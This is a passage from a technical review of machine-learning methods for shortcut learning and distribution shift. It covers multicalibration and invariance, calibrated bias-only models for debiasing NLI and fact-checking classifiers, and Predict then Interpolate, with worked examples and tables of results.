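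This function exposes the shortcut. Consider the images with a score of 0.654, where colour indicates a positive label and shape a negative one. In the pool, 65.4% of them are positive, with weight 0.94, and 34.6% are negative, with weight 1.33. The weighted error is

0.654 × 0.94 × (1 − 0.654) + 0.346 × 1.33 × (0 − 0.654) = −0.089.

The sign is negative because the score is too high for environment A, where only 57% of such images are positive. In general, weighting the pool by h_e reproduces environment e, so exact multicalibration for all the h_e is the same as calibration in every training environment. Wald and colleagues had already linked calibration in every training environment to invariance.

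### The approximate equivalence

Real predictors satisfy such conditions only approximately, and Wu and colleagues worked out how much the approximation costs. They measure the violation by

K₂(f, h) = the average over scores v of ( E[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] )².

A predictor is α-approximately multicalibrated if K₂ is at most α for every h in the family. To define approximate invariance, split the predictor as IRM does, into features Φ and a function g of those features, so that f = g ∘ Φ. Let R_e be the mean squared error in environment e. The predictor is ε-approximately invariant if, in every environment, no other function of the same features has an R_e lower by more than ε. The theorem has two directions:

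- If f is α-approximately multicalibrated for all the h_e, and g never gives two different feature values the same prediction, then f is 2√α-approximately invariant.
- If f is α-approximately invariant, then it is √(α/D)-approximately multicalibrated for all the h_e, where D is the share of the training data that comes from the smallest environment.

The square root in the first bound comes from converting an average squared gap into an average absolute gap. The factor of 2 appears because correcting the scores can lower the squared error by at most twice the average gap. D appears because an environment that makes up a share D of the data can have density ratios as large as 1/D. If one hospital supplies 1% of the patients, the second bound is ten times √α.

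The bounds are loose. For the combined predictor on Colored MNIST, K₂ is 0.0028 in both training environments, so the theorem guarantees that correcting the predictor's scores within either environment would lower the squared error by at most 0.107. The actual reductions are 0.0027 in environment A and 0.0030 in environment B. A bound of 0.107 is weak because always answering 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25.

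A small violation in training can also become large at test. The test distribution is 8 times environment A minus 7 times environment B, and its density ratio is the same combination of h_A and h_B. The combined predictor's errors have opposite signs in A and B, so subtracting B adds to the error instead of cancelling it, and the test error is 8 + 7 = 15 times as large. K₂ rises by a factor of 15², from 0.0028 to 0.64.

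Wu and colleagues also show that, under covariate shift, a multicalibrated predictor with a rich enough family of functions of the inputs comes within 3γ of the lowest possible squared error on every target distribution covered. The required tolerance is γ⁶/(256m²), where m is the number of distinct scores. For ten scores and γ = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is far too small for any dataset to verify.

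### The price of a richer family

Adding grouping functions protects against more shifts. As long as they depend only on the inputs, it does no harm in principle, because the best predictor from all the inputs, E[Y | X], is multicalibrated for every one of them. Functions of the label are different. Add h(x, y) = y to a family that already contains the constant function. Multicalibration then requires both E[Y(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0 and E[Y − v | f(X) = v] = 0. Subtracting v times the second equation from the first gives

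E[(Y − v)² | f(X) = v] = 0,

so every prediction must equal the label exactly. With noisy labels, no predictor can do this. The function h = y corresponds to a change in prevalence, and no score strictly between 0 and 1 stays correct after one. (Calibrating separately in chosen groups can handle differences in prevalence, as the later section on chest drains explains.)

A predictor that is calibrated on the pooled data is multicalibrated with respect to a grouping function h exactly when h is uncorrelated with the label among cases with the same score. Wu and colleagues proved that these functions form a linear space spanned by the density ratios of all the distributions on which the predictor is still calibrated. The chosen family of grouping functions therefore determines the distribution shifts under which the predictor stays calibrated.

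For predictors that use only some of the inputs, the choice is a trade-off between accuracy and invariance. Colored MNIST has three natural options:

| Cues used | Accuracy on pooled data | Shifts that leave the predictor calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 85% | Some combinations of shape and colour become more common, with the same label frequencies |
| Shape | 75% | Colour changes in any way, with the same relation between shape and label |
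| None (always 0.5) | 50% | The images of each class change in any way, with the same prevalence |

Using fewer cues can leave a predictor exposed to shifts that using more cues would protect against. For example, if red digits became more common but label frequencies stayed the same for each combination of cues, the predictor that uses more cues would stay calibrated and the one that uses fewer would not.

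### MC-Pseudolabel, step by step

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, starts from a model produced by ordinary training. It first trains a second model, the environment classifier, to estimate the probability that a case comes from each environment, given its inputs and label. The grouping functions are weighted sums of these probabilities. The algorithm then repeats five steps.

1. Round the model's predictions to a grid, so that the cases fall into bins with equal predictions. The number of bins starts at 10 and grows as long as 90% of the cases are in bins of at least 30.
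2. In each bin, use linear regression to predict the true label from the environment probabilities.
3. Replace every training label with the regression's output, called a pseudolabel.
4. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the inputs alone. This step is necessary because the pseudolabels depend on the true labels, which are unknown for new cases.
5. Subtract the pseudolabels' squared error from that of the rounded predictions. Stop when this gap no longer shrinks, and return the last rounded model that entered the loop.

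The gap measures how much the environment reveals about the label once the prediction is known, and it should be zero for an invariant model. Wu and colleagues proved that if the gap is at most α/B, the returned model is α-approximately multicalibrated for every function in the family whose square never exceeds B. Their proof of convergence to the predictor that uses only the stable features applies only to normally distributed data with a suitable family. Squared error on the training data can rise during the process because the model stops using a shortcut that helps on those data.

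In a synthetic test, nine stable variables plus noise determined the outcome. A tenth variable was a shortcut equal to 1.25 times the outcome in one training environment, 0.75 times in the other, and −1 times at test, also with noise. At first the pseudolabels of the two environments differed clearly from the model's predictions, but by the fourth round the difference had almost vanished. The pseudolabels were less correlated with the shortcut than the true labels were, so the retrained model relied on it less. The final error matched that of the rival methods at their best settings.

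The algorithm is for regression, and Wu and colleagues left classification to future work. One obstacle appears in the idealised Colored MNIST problem, where each of the four scores belongs to a single combination of shape and colour. Within each combination, the environment probabilities depend only on whether colour agrees with the label, and that agreement determines the label. The pseudolabels then equal the true labels, so retraining changes nothing and the algorithm returns the model that uses the shortcut.

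### Poverty, income and ship power

Wu and colleagues tested MC-Pseudolabel on three regression tasks. In PovertyMap, the environments were rural and urban areas, and the test data came from unseen countries. The second task was to predict personal income from American census data, with groups of occupations as environments and different occupations in the test data. The third, VesselPower, was to predict a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data, with test data from other times and wind speeds. VesselPower has no labelled environments, so Wu and colleagues based the grouping functions on the squared error of a simple linear model, assuming that cases with large errors belong to a hidden minority.

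Wu and colleagues tried 20 random settings of each method on each dataset. They chose among these settings in several ways, including by average performance on validation data from the training environments and, as an "oracle", by performance on data from the target distribution. They repeated the procedure three times, or over five splits of the data for PovertyMap. In the selected results below, income errors are root mean squared errors (lower is better), and PovertyMap scores are correlations between predicted and actual wealth in either rural or urban areas, whichever correlation is lower (higher is better).

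| Method | Income, ordinary selection | Income, oracle | PovertyMap, ordinary selection | PovertyMap, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Information-bottleneck IRM | 0.463 | 0.438 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GroupDRO | 0.481 | 0.433 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 | 0.411 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
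| ERM trained on target data | – | 0.332 | – | 0.71 |

(Wald and colleagues designed CLOvE for classification, so the version here must be an adaptation.)

MC-Pseudolabel's advantage is clear only on the income data. There it beat CLOvE, the best rival under ordinary selection, by 0.027, with standard errors of 0.009 and 0.005, and closed about 38% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target data. On PovertyMap it beat ERM by 0.02, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.06. On VesselPower its error was 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the two best rivals, with standard errors of about 0.2. With oracle selection, one of those rivals did slightly better, with an error of 1.49 compared with MC-Pseudolabel's 1.52.

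MC-Pseudolabel's practical advantage may be that it needs less tuning. The best penalty weight λ for CLOvE depends on a shift the engineer has not yet seen. Without the oracle, CLOvE's correlation on PovertyMap dropped from 0.51 to 0.46. MC-Pseudolabel has no such weight to set. On VesselPower, its errors on training-like data also closely tracked its errors on shifted data, unlike ERM's, so an engineer could choose settings without target data.

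None of these experiments reports a calibration error on the shifted data. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Root mean squared error penalises biased predictions but doesn't separate bias from noise. The method improved income predictions for new occupations, but we don't know whether people in those occupations with a given predicted income earned that amount on average.

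### Approximate ratios, missing groups and new bounds

Later work on covariate shift has dealt with families that contain only an approximation of the density ratio. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, proved that multicalibration carries over to a target population with an extra error proportional to the distance between the true ratio and the nearest function in the family. The choice of family mattered in their simulations, as it did in the turnout experiment. On curved, irregular shifts, MCBoost with decision trees reduced both bias and squared error much more than MCBoost with linear or constant corrections. But when neither the search for errors nor the initial model had access to the variables that defined the groups, every version left the groups' bias almost unchanged.

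In principle, multicalibration does not conflict with accuracy, because perfect predictions are multicalibrated. But Ye and Li also found two problems with limited data that Kim and colleagues' theory does not include. Splitting the cases into many groups and score ranges slightly raised the overall squared error compared with ordinary boosting, and too many rounds of correction made the model fit noise. Ye and Li recommend using cross-validation to decide when to stop correcting.

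A theorem in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) covers the opposite situation, where the inputs keep their distribution and the labels may change in any way. An engineer refits the best predictor to the new labels using only a fixed set of features Z. For a group with indicator function h, the largest possible multicalibration error is the average of Var(h(X) | Z), the uncertainty about group membership that remains once Z is known. If Z contains no information about age and half the patients are older, this maximum is 0.25. It occurs when all the older patients are ill, none of the younger ones are, and everyone receives a score of 0.5.

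Meta applies multicalibration to hundreds of its models, using an algorithm based on decision trees described in *MCGrad* (2025). In live tests on 27 of these models, the algorithm significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, on 24. The benefit may be smaller for models that are already well calibrated. *When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen et al., 2024) found that such models tend to be fairly multicalibrated without further work, while uncalibrated models and large vision and language models can gain. Neither finding covers the case where a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

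The newest theory helps little in that case. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined a measure, shift multiaccuracy error, that requires labels for the training data but not the test data. It is small if a classifier disagrees with each member of a reference class on the test inputs no more often than that member was wrong in training. The classifier's test error is at most this measure plus λ, the lowest sum of training and test error for any single member of the class. Older bounds of this kind also included the class's best training error, a term Stavropoulos showed to be unnecessary.

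Suppose the reference class for Colored MNIST consists of the rules "follow shape" and "follow colour". Shape is wrong 25% of the time in both training and test, so λ is 0.5. The lowest achievable shift multiaccuracy error is 0.15, which gives an error bound of 65%, worse than guessing. The classifier with this lowest multiaccuracy error follows colour on 57% of the test images where shape and colour disagree, because colour was more reliable in training, and it is wrong on 62% of the test set.

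## Debiasing language classifiers with a calibrated bias-only model

IRM, CLOvE and MC-Pseudolabel all detect shortcuts by comparing environments. Researchers who work with text often have only one large dataset, but they may already know which shortcut it contains. Ensemble debiasing uses that knowledge to train a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the shortcut alone. It then uses that model's probabilities to cancel the shortcut's influence on a main model. If the bias-only model is miscalibrated, this correction removes too much or too little of that influence.

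### Giveaway words

In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In MNLI, a widely used training set, hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise tend to be entailed, so a model can do well by comparing words. In the test set HANS, hypotheses reuse the premise's words whether or not they follow from it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that BERT, a standard language model of the time, was 84.3% accurate on new MNLI pairs but 61.1% accurate on HANS, where guessing gives 50%.

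The hypothesis alone can also reveal the label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Fact checking has a similar problem. In the FEVER dataset, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, but certain words in the claims are strongly associated with one answer. These words can mislead a model on the FEVER-Symmetric test sets. BERT's accuracy fell from 85.8% on ordinary FEVER data to 57.9% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric.

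### Dividing out the shortcut

An engineer can't simply delete word overlap from a pair of sentences, because the shared words also carry the meaning. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, showed how to remove its influence from the probabilities instead. Let B be the shortcut, or bias, and S the rest of the input, the signal. Assume that S and B are independent once the label Y is known. Then:

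1. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | S, B) is proportional to P(Y | S) × P(B | Y, S).
2. By independence, P(B | Y, S) equals P(B | Y).
3. By Bayes' rule again, P(B | Y) is proportional to P(Y | B) / P(Y).

Together these steps give

P(Y | S, B) ∝ P(Y | S) × P(Y | B) / P(Y).

The same rule combined shape and colour in Colored MNIST, where probabilities of 0.75 and 0.85 for the same label became 0.944. It can be reversed to recover the 0.75 from shape by dividing 0.944 by 0.85 and 0.056 by 0.15, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Dividing a language model's probabilities in the same way would give P(Y | S), which stays calibrated however the relation between the shortcut and the label changes, as long as prevalence and the signal's relation to the label stay the same.

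### Four ways to train the main model

Product of experts, the simplest method, multiplies the main model's probabilities p by the bias-only model's probabilities b during training:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

where softmax rescales the products to add up to 1. The program computes the loss on p̂ but adjusts only the main model, which then works alone at test. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when p̂ equals P(Y | S, B), so the ideal main model is proportional to P(Y | S, B) / b. If b is correct and the labels are equally common, this is P(Y | S). In practice, the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already answers correctly with high confidence.

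In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) independently proposed a similar method, DRiFt, which combines the models' logits instead of their probabilities. After rescaling, the two combinations are mathematically the same, so differences between the methods' results come from implementation and chance.

Inverse reweighting instead trains the main model alone and weights each example by 1/b, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. An example has a weight of about 1.1 if that probability is 0.9, and a weight of 10 if it is 0.1. In the weighted data, label frequencies for a given input are proportional to P(Y | S, B) / b, so the ideal main model is the same as before.

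Learned-Mixin, also from Clark and colleagues' 2019 paper, is for cases where independence fails. It lets the main model choose how far to trust the shortcut for each input x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b).

The gate g(x) is learned and cannot be negative. Clark and colleagues showed why it can help by planting a shortcut in MNLI. In 80% of the pairs, the hypothesis began with a marker that matched the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, this marker was random. A second marker, at the end of the hypothesis, indicated which kind of pair it was. With product of experts, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's contribution where the first marker was random. It gave the label indicated by that marker an average probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%. Learned-Mixin set the gate to almost zero for these pairs and gave 34.5%.

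The gate can also shrink to zero for every input, which lets the main model learn the shortcut. To prevent this, another version adds a penalty that gets smaller as the gated bias-only probabilities move away from uniform. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's weight on the test set because they had no suitable validation data.

### An overconfident bias-only model

Suppose there are two equally common labels. For some input, the signal gives one label a probability of 0.6 and the shortcut gives it 0.7. The correct combined probability is

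(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.778.

A calibrated bias-only model would say 0.7, and dividing by it would return 0.6. But suppose the bias-only model says 0.9. The debiased probability is then

(0.778 / 0.9) / (0.778 / 0.9 + 0.222 / 0.1) = 0.864 / 3.086 = 0.28.

The model now favours the other label, although both the signal and the shortcut were evidence for the first. The table repeats the calculation for other bias-only probabilities and for a stronger signal, with the true probability given the shortcut fixed at 0.7.

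| Bias-only model's probability | Debiased probability, signal gives 0.6 | Debiased probability, signal gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

An underconfident bias-only model leaves the main model partly reliant on the shortcut, and an overconfident one makes it overcorrect. When the signal is strong, the main model still predicts the correct label in both cases, but its confidence is wrong.

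Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved a general version of this result for two equally common labels. Take all the cases that receive the same probability l from the bias-only model. Its calibration error on them is the distance between l and the label's actual frequency. Debiasing performance is the share of these cases where the ideal debiased model gives the answer that the signal favours. The theorem states that once the calibration error reaches a threshold δ, increasing it further makes debiasing performance worse. (Strictly, their proof shows that performance cannot improve, because it can stay level between one flipped answer and the next.)

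The threshold depends on three quantities, l₀, ε and α. Among cases with the same score, the true shortcut probabilities all lie within ε of a central value l₀. The signal's certainty in its least certain case is α, which is always at least 0.5. The threshold is below 2ε if

α < 1/2 + ε / (2l₀(1 − l₀) + 2ε²).

For l₀ = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.62. If the signal is sometimes less certain than that, a calibration error of 0.1 exceeds the threshold. The bounds on the threshold rise with α, because strong signals can withstand larger errors. For example, if the true shortcut probability is always 0.7 and the signal always gives one label a probability of at least 0.6, the bias-only model can output any probability between 0.61 and 0.78 without flipping an answer. If the signal always gives one label at least 0.9, the safe range is 0.21 to 0.95.

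A second theorem concerns accuracy on ordinary data, where the shortcut still works. Debiasing changes the best possible predictor's answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than the predictor does. In the example, the bias-only model gives it 0.9 and the predictor gives it 0.778, so the answer changes. Calibrating an overconfident bias-only model should therefore improve accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, but calibrating an underconfident one can lower accuracy on ordinary data.

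### Three stages instead of two

Xiong and colleagues added a calibration stage between the usual two and called the method MoCaD, for modelling, calibrating and debiasing. They tried temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which computes new probabilities as

softmax(W log b + c).

W is a matrix with a row and a column for each class, and c is a list of constants. The program fits both to labelled data, with a penalty that keeps the off-diagonal entries of W and the constants small. Temperature scaling is the special case where every diagonal entry of W is 1/T and the other entries and the constants are zero. Dirichlet calibration can also shift probability from one class to another, which can change the model's answer.

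The researchers measured calibration with a class-wise ECE, which compares probability with frequency for every class rather than only the chosen one. These are the results for the bias-only models on their training datasets, in per cent:

| Bias-only model's input | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Dirichlet | Accuracy, uncalibrated | Accuracy, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim only | 7.11 | 6.23 | 1.73 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
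| MNLI, word overlap | 9.83 | 7.70 | 4.47 | 54.8 | 69.9 |
| MNLI, hypothesis only | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.87 | 63.8 | 64.0 |

They then trained BERT with each of the four debiasing methods. The figures below are the debiased models' accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. Ordinary training gave 56.5% on FEVER-Symmetric v1 and 61.2% on HANS.

| Method | FEVER-Symmetric v1, uncalibrated | Temperature | Dirichlet | HANS, uncalibrated | Temperature | Dirichlet |
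|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| DRiFt | 62.3 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Inverse reweighting | 60.8 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 59.8 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 |

The evidence is strongest on FEVER-Symmetric, where Dirichlet calibration improved product of experts by 3.9 points, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.1 between runs. The 2.6-point gain on HANS is less certain because the standard deviations were 3.4 and 1.5. A later variant of product of experts, in *Guide the Learner* (2023), accounts for how similarly the two models weigh individual words. It reached 67.0% on FEVER-Symmetric v1, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

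Better calibration may not account for the whole gain, because Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap model's accuracy by 15 points, and a more accurate bias-only model gives a better correction. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the model's answers. With product of experts, it added only 1.3 points on FEVER-Symmetric and 1.0 on HANS. The researchers also compared Dirichlet calibrators saved at different points during fitting. The debiased model was less accurate when the bias-only model's calibration error was higher, as the theorem predicts.

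The results on ordinary MNLI data fit the second theorem. The word-overlap model was overconfident, and using it in product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 82.8%. Dirichlet calibration raised it to 84.1%. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%.

Learned-Mixin got worse on HANS after calibration. Xiong and colleagues explain that its trainable gate changes which bias-only model is best, so their theorems do not cover it. A more specific reason may be that Learned-Mixin can undo the calibration, because the gate g(x) acts in the formula as a temperature of 1/g(x) that the method sets for each input.

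Calibration also made little difference on photographs. Xiong and colleagues trained a network on nine classes from ImageNet, using a bias-only model that relied on texture because it was limited to small patches of each image. On a set of difficult photographs, product of experts scored 31.8% without calibration, 31.9% with temperature scaling and 30.5% with Dirichlet calibration. They suggest that people disagree less about whether a picture shows a bird than about whether one sentence entails another. That would make the signal more certain, so the bias-only model could be further off without changing an answer. They did not measure that certainty, so the explanation is untested.

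### The debiased model's own confidence

Xiong and colleagues calibrated the bias-only model but measured only the accuracy of the debiased model. Accuracy alone would not reveal an error like the fall from 0.90 to 0.70 in the example with a strong signal.

Utama and colleagues had measured the confidence of debiased models a year earlier, while testing their own method, confidence regularization. It first trains an ordinary model, called the teacher. For each training example, β is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. The method then softens the teacher's probabilities t by computing

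new probability of class j = tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β),

and trains the main model to reproduce the result. If the teacher gives three classes 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the first falls to 0.87 when β is 0.1 and to 0.47 when β is 0.8. The main model thus still learns from examples that the shortcut can solve, but learns to be less sure about them.

Confidence regularization was about as accurate as product of experts on HANS, and did not reduce accuracy on MNLI. It was also the best calibrated on MNLI:

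| Training | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) | MNLI ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 61.1 | 9.0 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 | 7.7 |
| Learned-Mixin | 84.2 | 64.9 | 9.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 69.1 | 5.4 |

These ECE figures come from in-distribution data. For HANS, the paper has only histograms of confidence on one type of misleading sentence. The regularized model was less confident on these sentences, and its more confident answers were more often right. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure calibration on HANS as a whole. The softened targets also aren't estimates of P(Y | S). An example that both the signal and the shortcut get right still receives a low target, so the method lowers confidence without estimating how much it should be lowered.

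Confidence regularization can soften the targets too much when most of the training data contain the shortcut. In a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to spot duplicates, word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the examples correctly, so most of the softened targets were close to uniform. Confidence regularization raised accuracy on misleading non-duplicate pairs only from 9.8% to 19.8%. Product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but reduced accuracy on true duplicates in the same test set from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularization reduced it to 91.0%.

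### Calibration when the shortcut reverses

In October 2026, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measured both ranking and calibration on data where a known shortcut reverses. They assumed, like Clark and colleagues, that the signal and the shortcut are independent given the label. The log-odds of a positive label then split into two parts:

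log-odds from the whole text = log-odds from the signal + λ(s),

where λ(s) is the logarithm of how much more often shortcut value s occurs with positive labels than with negative ones. Their method does not need a bias-only model. A program rewrites the text once for each value of the shortcut, and the method averages the language model's predictions over the versions.

The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model classified solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, the model classified biographies as describing an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was gender. In the training data, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed these shares. The figures are averages over six language models with 1.5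 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict both the text and the label.

| Method | Maths AUC | Maths ECE | Occupation AUC | Occupation ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.894 | 0.271 | 0.572 |
| Opinion replaced by "unsure" | 0.700 | 0.447 | – | – |
| Average with equal weights | 0.700 | 0.153 | 0.913 | 0.176 |
| Average weighted by the model | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.930 | 0.051 |
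| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.132 | 0.938 | 0.067 |

Removing a shortcut can repair a classifier's ranking but leave its probabilities miscalibrated. In maths, replacing the opinion with "unsure" gave the same AUC as averaging with equal weights, but one method had almost three times the ECE of the other. Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, averaging with any fixed weights gives the best possible ranking but generally the wrong probabilities. Suppose the signal alone gives a biography a probability of 0.9. With a shortcut this strong, the two versions of the text would receive 0.99 and 0.32, and their equal average would be only 0.66.

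The correct weights depend on how often each shortcut value accompanied similar text in training. The model-weighted version estimates these weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each rewritten text. This worked well for models fine-tuned on whole texts. For models fine-tuned only on the labels, the estimated weights were poor, and the ECE for occupations was 0.229, compared with 0.151 for equal weights.

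*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) also reports calibration after debiasing, for multiple-choice questions where the model is biased toward a popular wrong answer. Its correction reduced the ECE of Gemma-2-9b from 0.447 to 0.178 on one set of such questions, a large improvement that still leaves substantial calibration error.

Newer models do much better on HANS. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On 300 HANS pairs, the five models with at least three billion parameters were 89% to 94% accurate, with ECEs of 0.025 to 0.087. The two smaller models were 68% and 74% accurate, with ECEs of 0.189 and 0.178.

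Temperature scaling with labelled HANS pairs reduced these two ECEs to 0.037 and 0.098, but it did not remove the shortcut. On false hypotheses like the one about the sleeping artist, the two models were right only 16% to 21% of the time. Since confidence in a two-class prediction cannot fall below 50%, the models remain overconfident by at least 29 points on those pairs at any temperature. The overall ECE does not show this because it pools those pairs with easier ones.

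### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these methods require an engineer to name the shortcut. Others use a deliberately weak model as the bias-only model, on the assumption that it learns easy cues first. Xiong and colleagues trained BERT on only 2,000 MNLI examples to get such a model. With this model, product of experts scored 69.0% on HANS, or 70.7% with Dirichlet calibration, about the same as with the hand-built word-overlap model.

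Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search instead. In their system, a language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short test that a computer can run. The system keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits each pattern out of some examples without changing their meaning and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same MNLI data, relied on only six. A correlation in the dataset therefore does not prove that a given model uses it. Retraining on groups balanced for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

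Protection against one shortcut may not extend to another. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested three misinformation detectors designed to resist bias. They used a language model to rewrite the texts so that simple or complex wording correlated with the label in training, and reversed the correlation at test. The detectors' average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 77–78% to 7–16%. An ordinary BERT detector's accuracy fell from 78% to 7%, so two of the three debiased detectors were barely better.

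## Stable classifiers, and how they can reuse unstable features

Ensemble debiasing requires an engineer to already suspect what the shortcut is. When the data come from several environments, the mistakes of ordinary classifiers can reveal it instead. In *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) used such mistakes to transfer knowledge of a shortcut from one task to another. They built on Predict then Interpolate, which they had published a year earlier. Both methods train a classifier to ignore the shortcut. Stable Feature Boosting, proposed in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, keeps the shortcut and uses unlabelled test data to learn how it relates to the label there.

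### Finding a shortcut from mistakes

Predict then Interpolate has three steps.

1. Train a separate classifier in each environment.
2. Run each classifier on the other environments, and split their examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a final classifier with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) to minimise the loss on the worst part.

On Colored MNIST, the best classifier for environment A follows colour, so in environment B it is right on the 90% of images where colour agrees with the label and wrong on the other 10%. If B is split into these two groups, colour is uninformative in an even mixture of them, because it always agrees with the label in one and never in the other. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in each group. The classifier with the lowest worst-case loss across the groups therefore uses only shape, and gives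 the label that shape indicates a probability of 0.75. Group DRO applied directly to A and B would not produce this classifier, because colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two environments.

Bao and colleagues prove that if a shortcut is stronger in B than in A, its correlation with the label reverses among the mistakes that B's classifier makes on A. The proof assumes that labels are balanced, that cues are independent given the label, and that classifiers draw their answers at random from their predicted probabilities. In this example, colour would agree with the label in only 31% of those mistakes.

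*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that methods of this kind need a shortcut whose strength varies between training environments. In a test on beer reviews with an artificial cue, Predict then Interpolate did better as the gap between the two training environments grew.

Even with a gap, splitting examples into right and wrong answers can remove the stable cue instead of the unstable one. Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time everywhere, while shape, the unstable cue, agrees 70% of the time in A and 80% in B. Both classifiers still follow colour, so the split still separates the images by colour. The final classifier then keeps shape and drops colour, even though colour is the stable cue.

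The method worked well where the shortcut was the stronger cue. On a version of Colored MNIST, its test accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 15.7% for ERM and 12.9% for IRM. IRM's result is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues got in their own test, probably because the researchers here chose settings using only validation data from the training environments.

They also trained a hair-colour classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, using men and women as the environments. They measured its worst-group accuracy for each of the other attributes, such as wearing a hat. The average was 87.0%, compared with 84.3% for group DRO on groups defined by gender and hair colour, 78.5% for IRM and 60.1% for ERM.

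### Carrying a shortcut to a new task

A dataset that isn't divided into environments may have the same shortcuts as one that is. For example, if a background of grass or desert misleads a classifier of cows and camels, it may also mislead a classifier of sheep and antelopes. Bao and colleagues call the task with environments the source task and the task without them the target task. They argue that input-label pairs alone are not enough to identify which cue is the shortcut. With coloured digits, for example, the shortcut is colour if the task is to name the digit and shape if it is to name the colour.

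A classifier that reuses features from a stable classifier trained on a source task can still fail when the bias changes. On coloured digits, a Predict then Interpolate classifier for odd digits was 70.9% accurate when the colour cue reversed, but a classifier for even digits built on its features was only 14.4% accurate. The first classifier did not use colour to make its predictions, but its features still contained colour information, which the second classifier learned to use.

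The researchers therefore transferred the shortcut itself. They split the source environments into right and wrong answers as before, then trained a network to place images with similar shortcuts close together. At each step, the program takes three batches of images with the same label from one environment. Another environment's classifier got the first two batches right and the third wrong. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the average features of the batches, the loss is

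max(0, δ + ‖z₁ − z₂‖² − ‖z₁ − z₃‖²).

The loss is zero when the distance from the first batch to the third exceeds the distance from the first to the second by at least a margin δ. All three batches must share a label, because otherwise the network could separate them by digit instead of colour. Among images labelled 3, for example, right and wrong answers differ mainly in whether the image has the colour that usually goes with 3.

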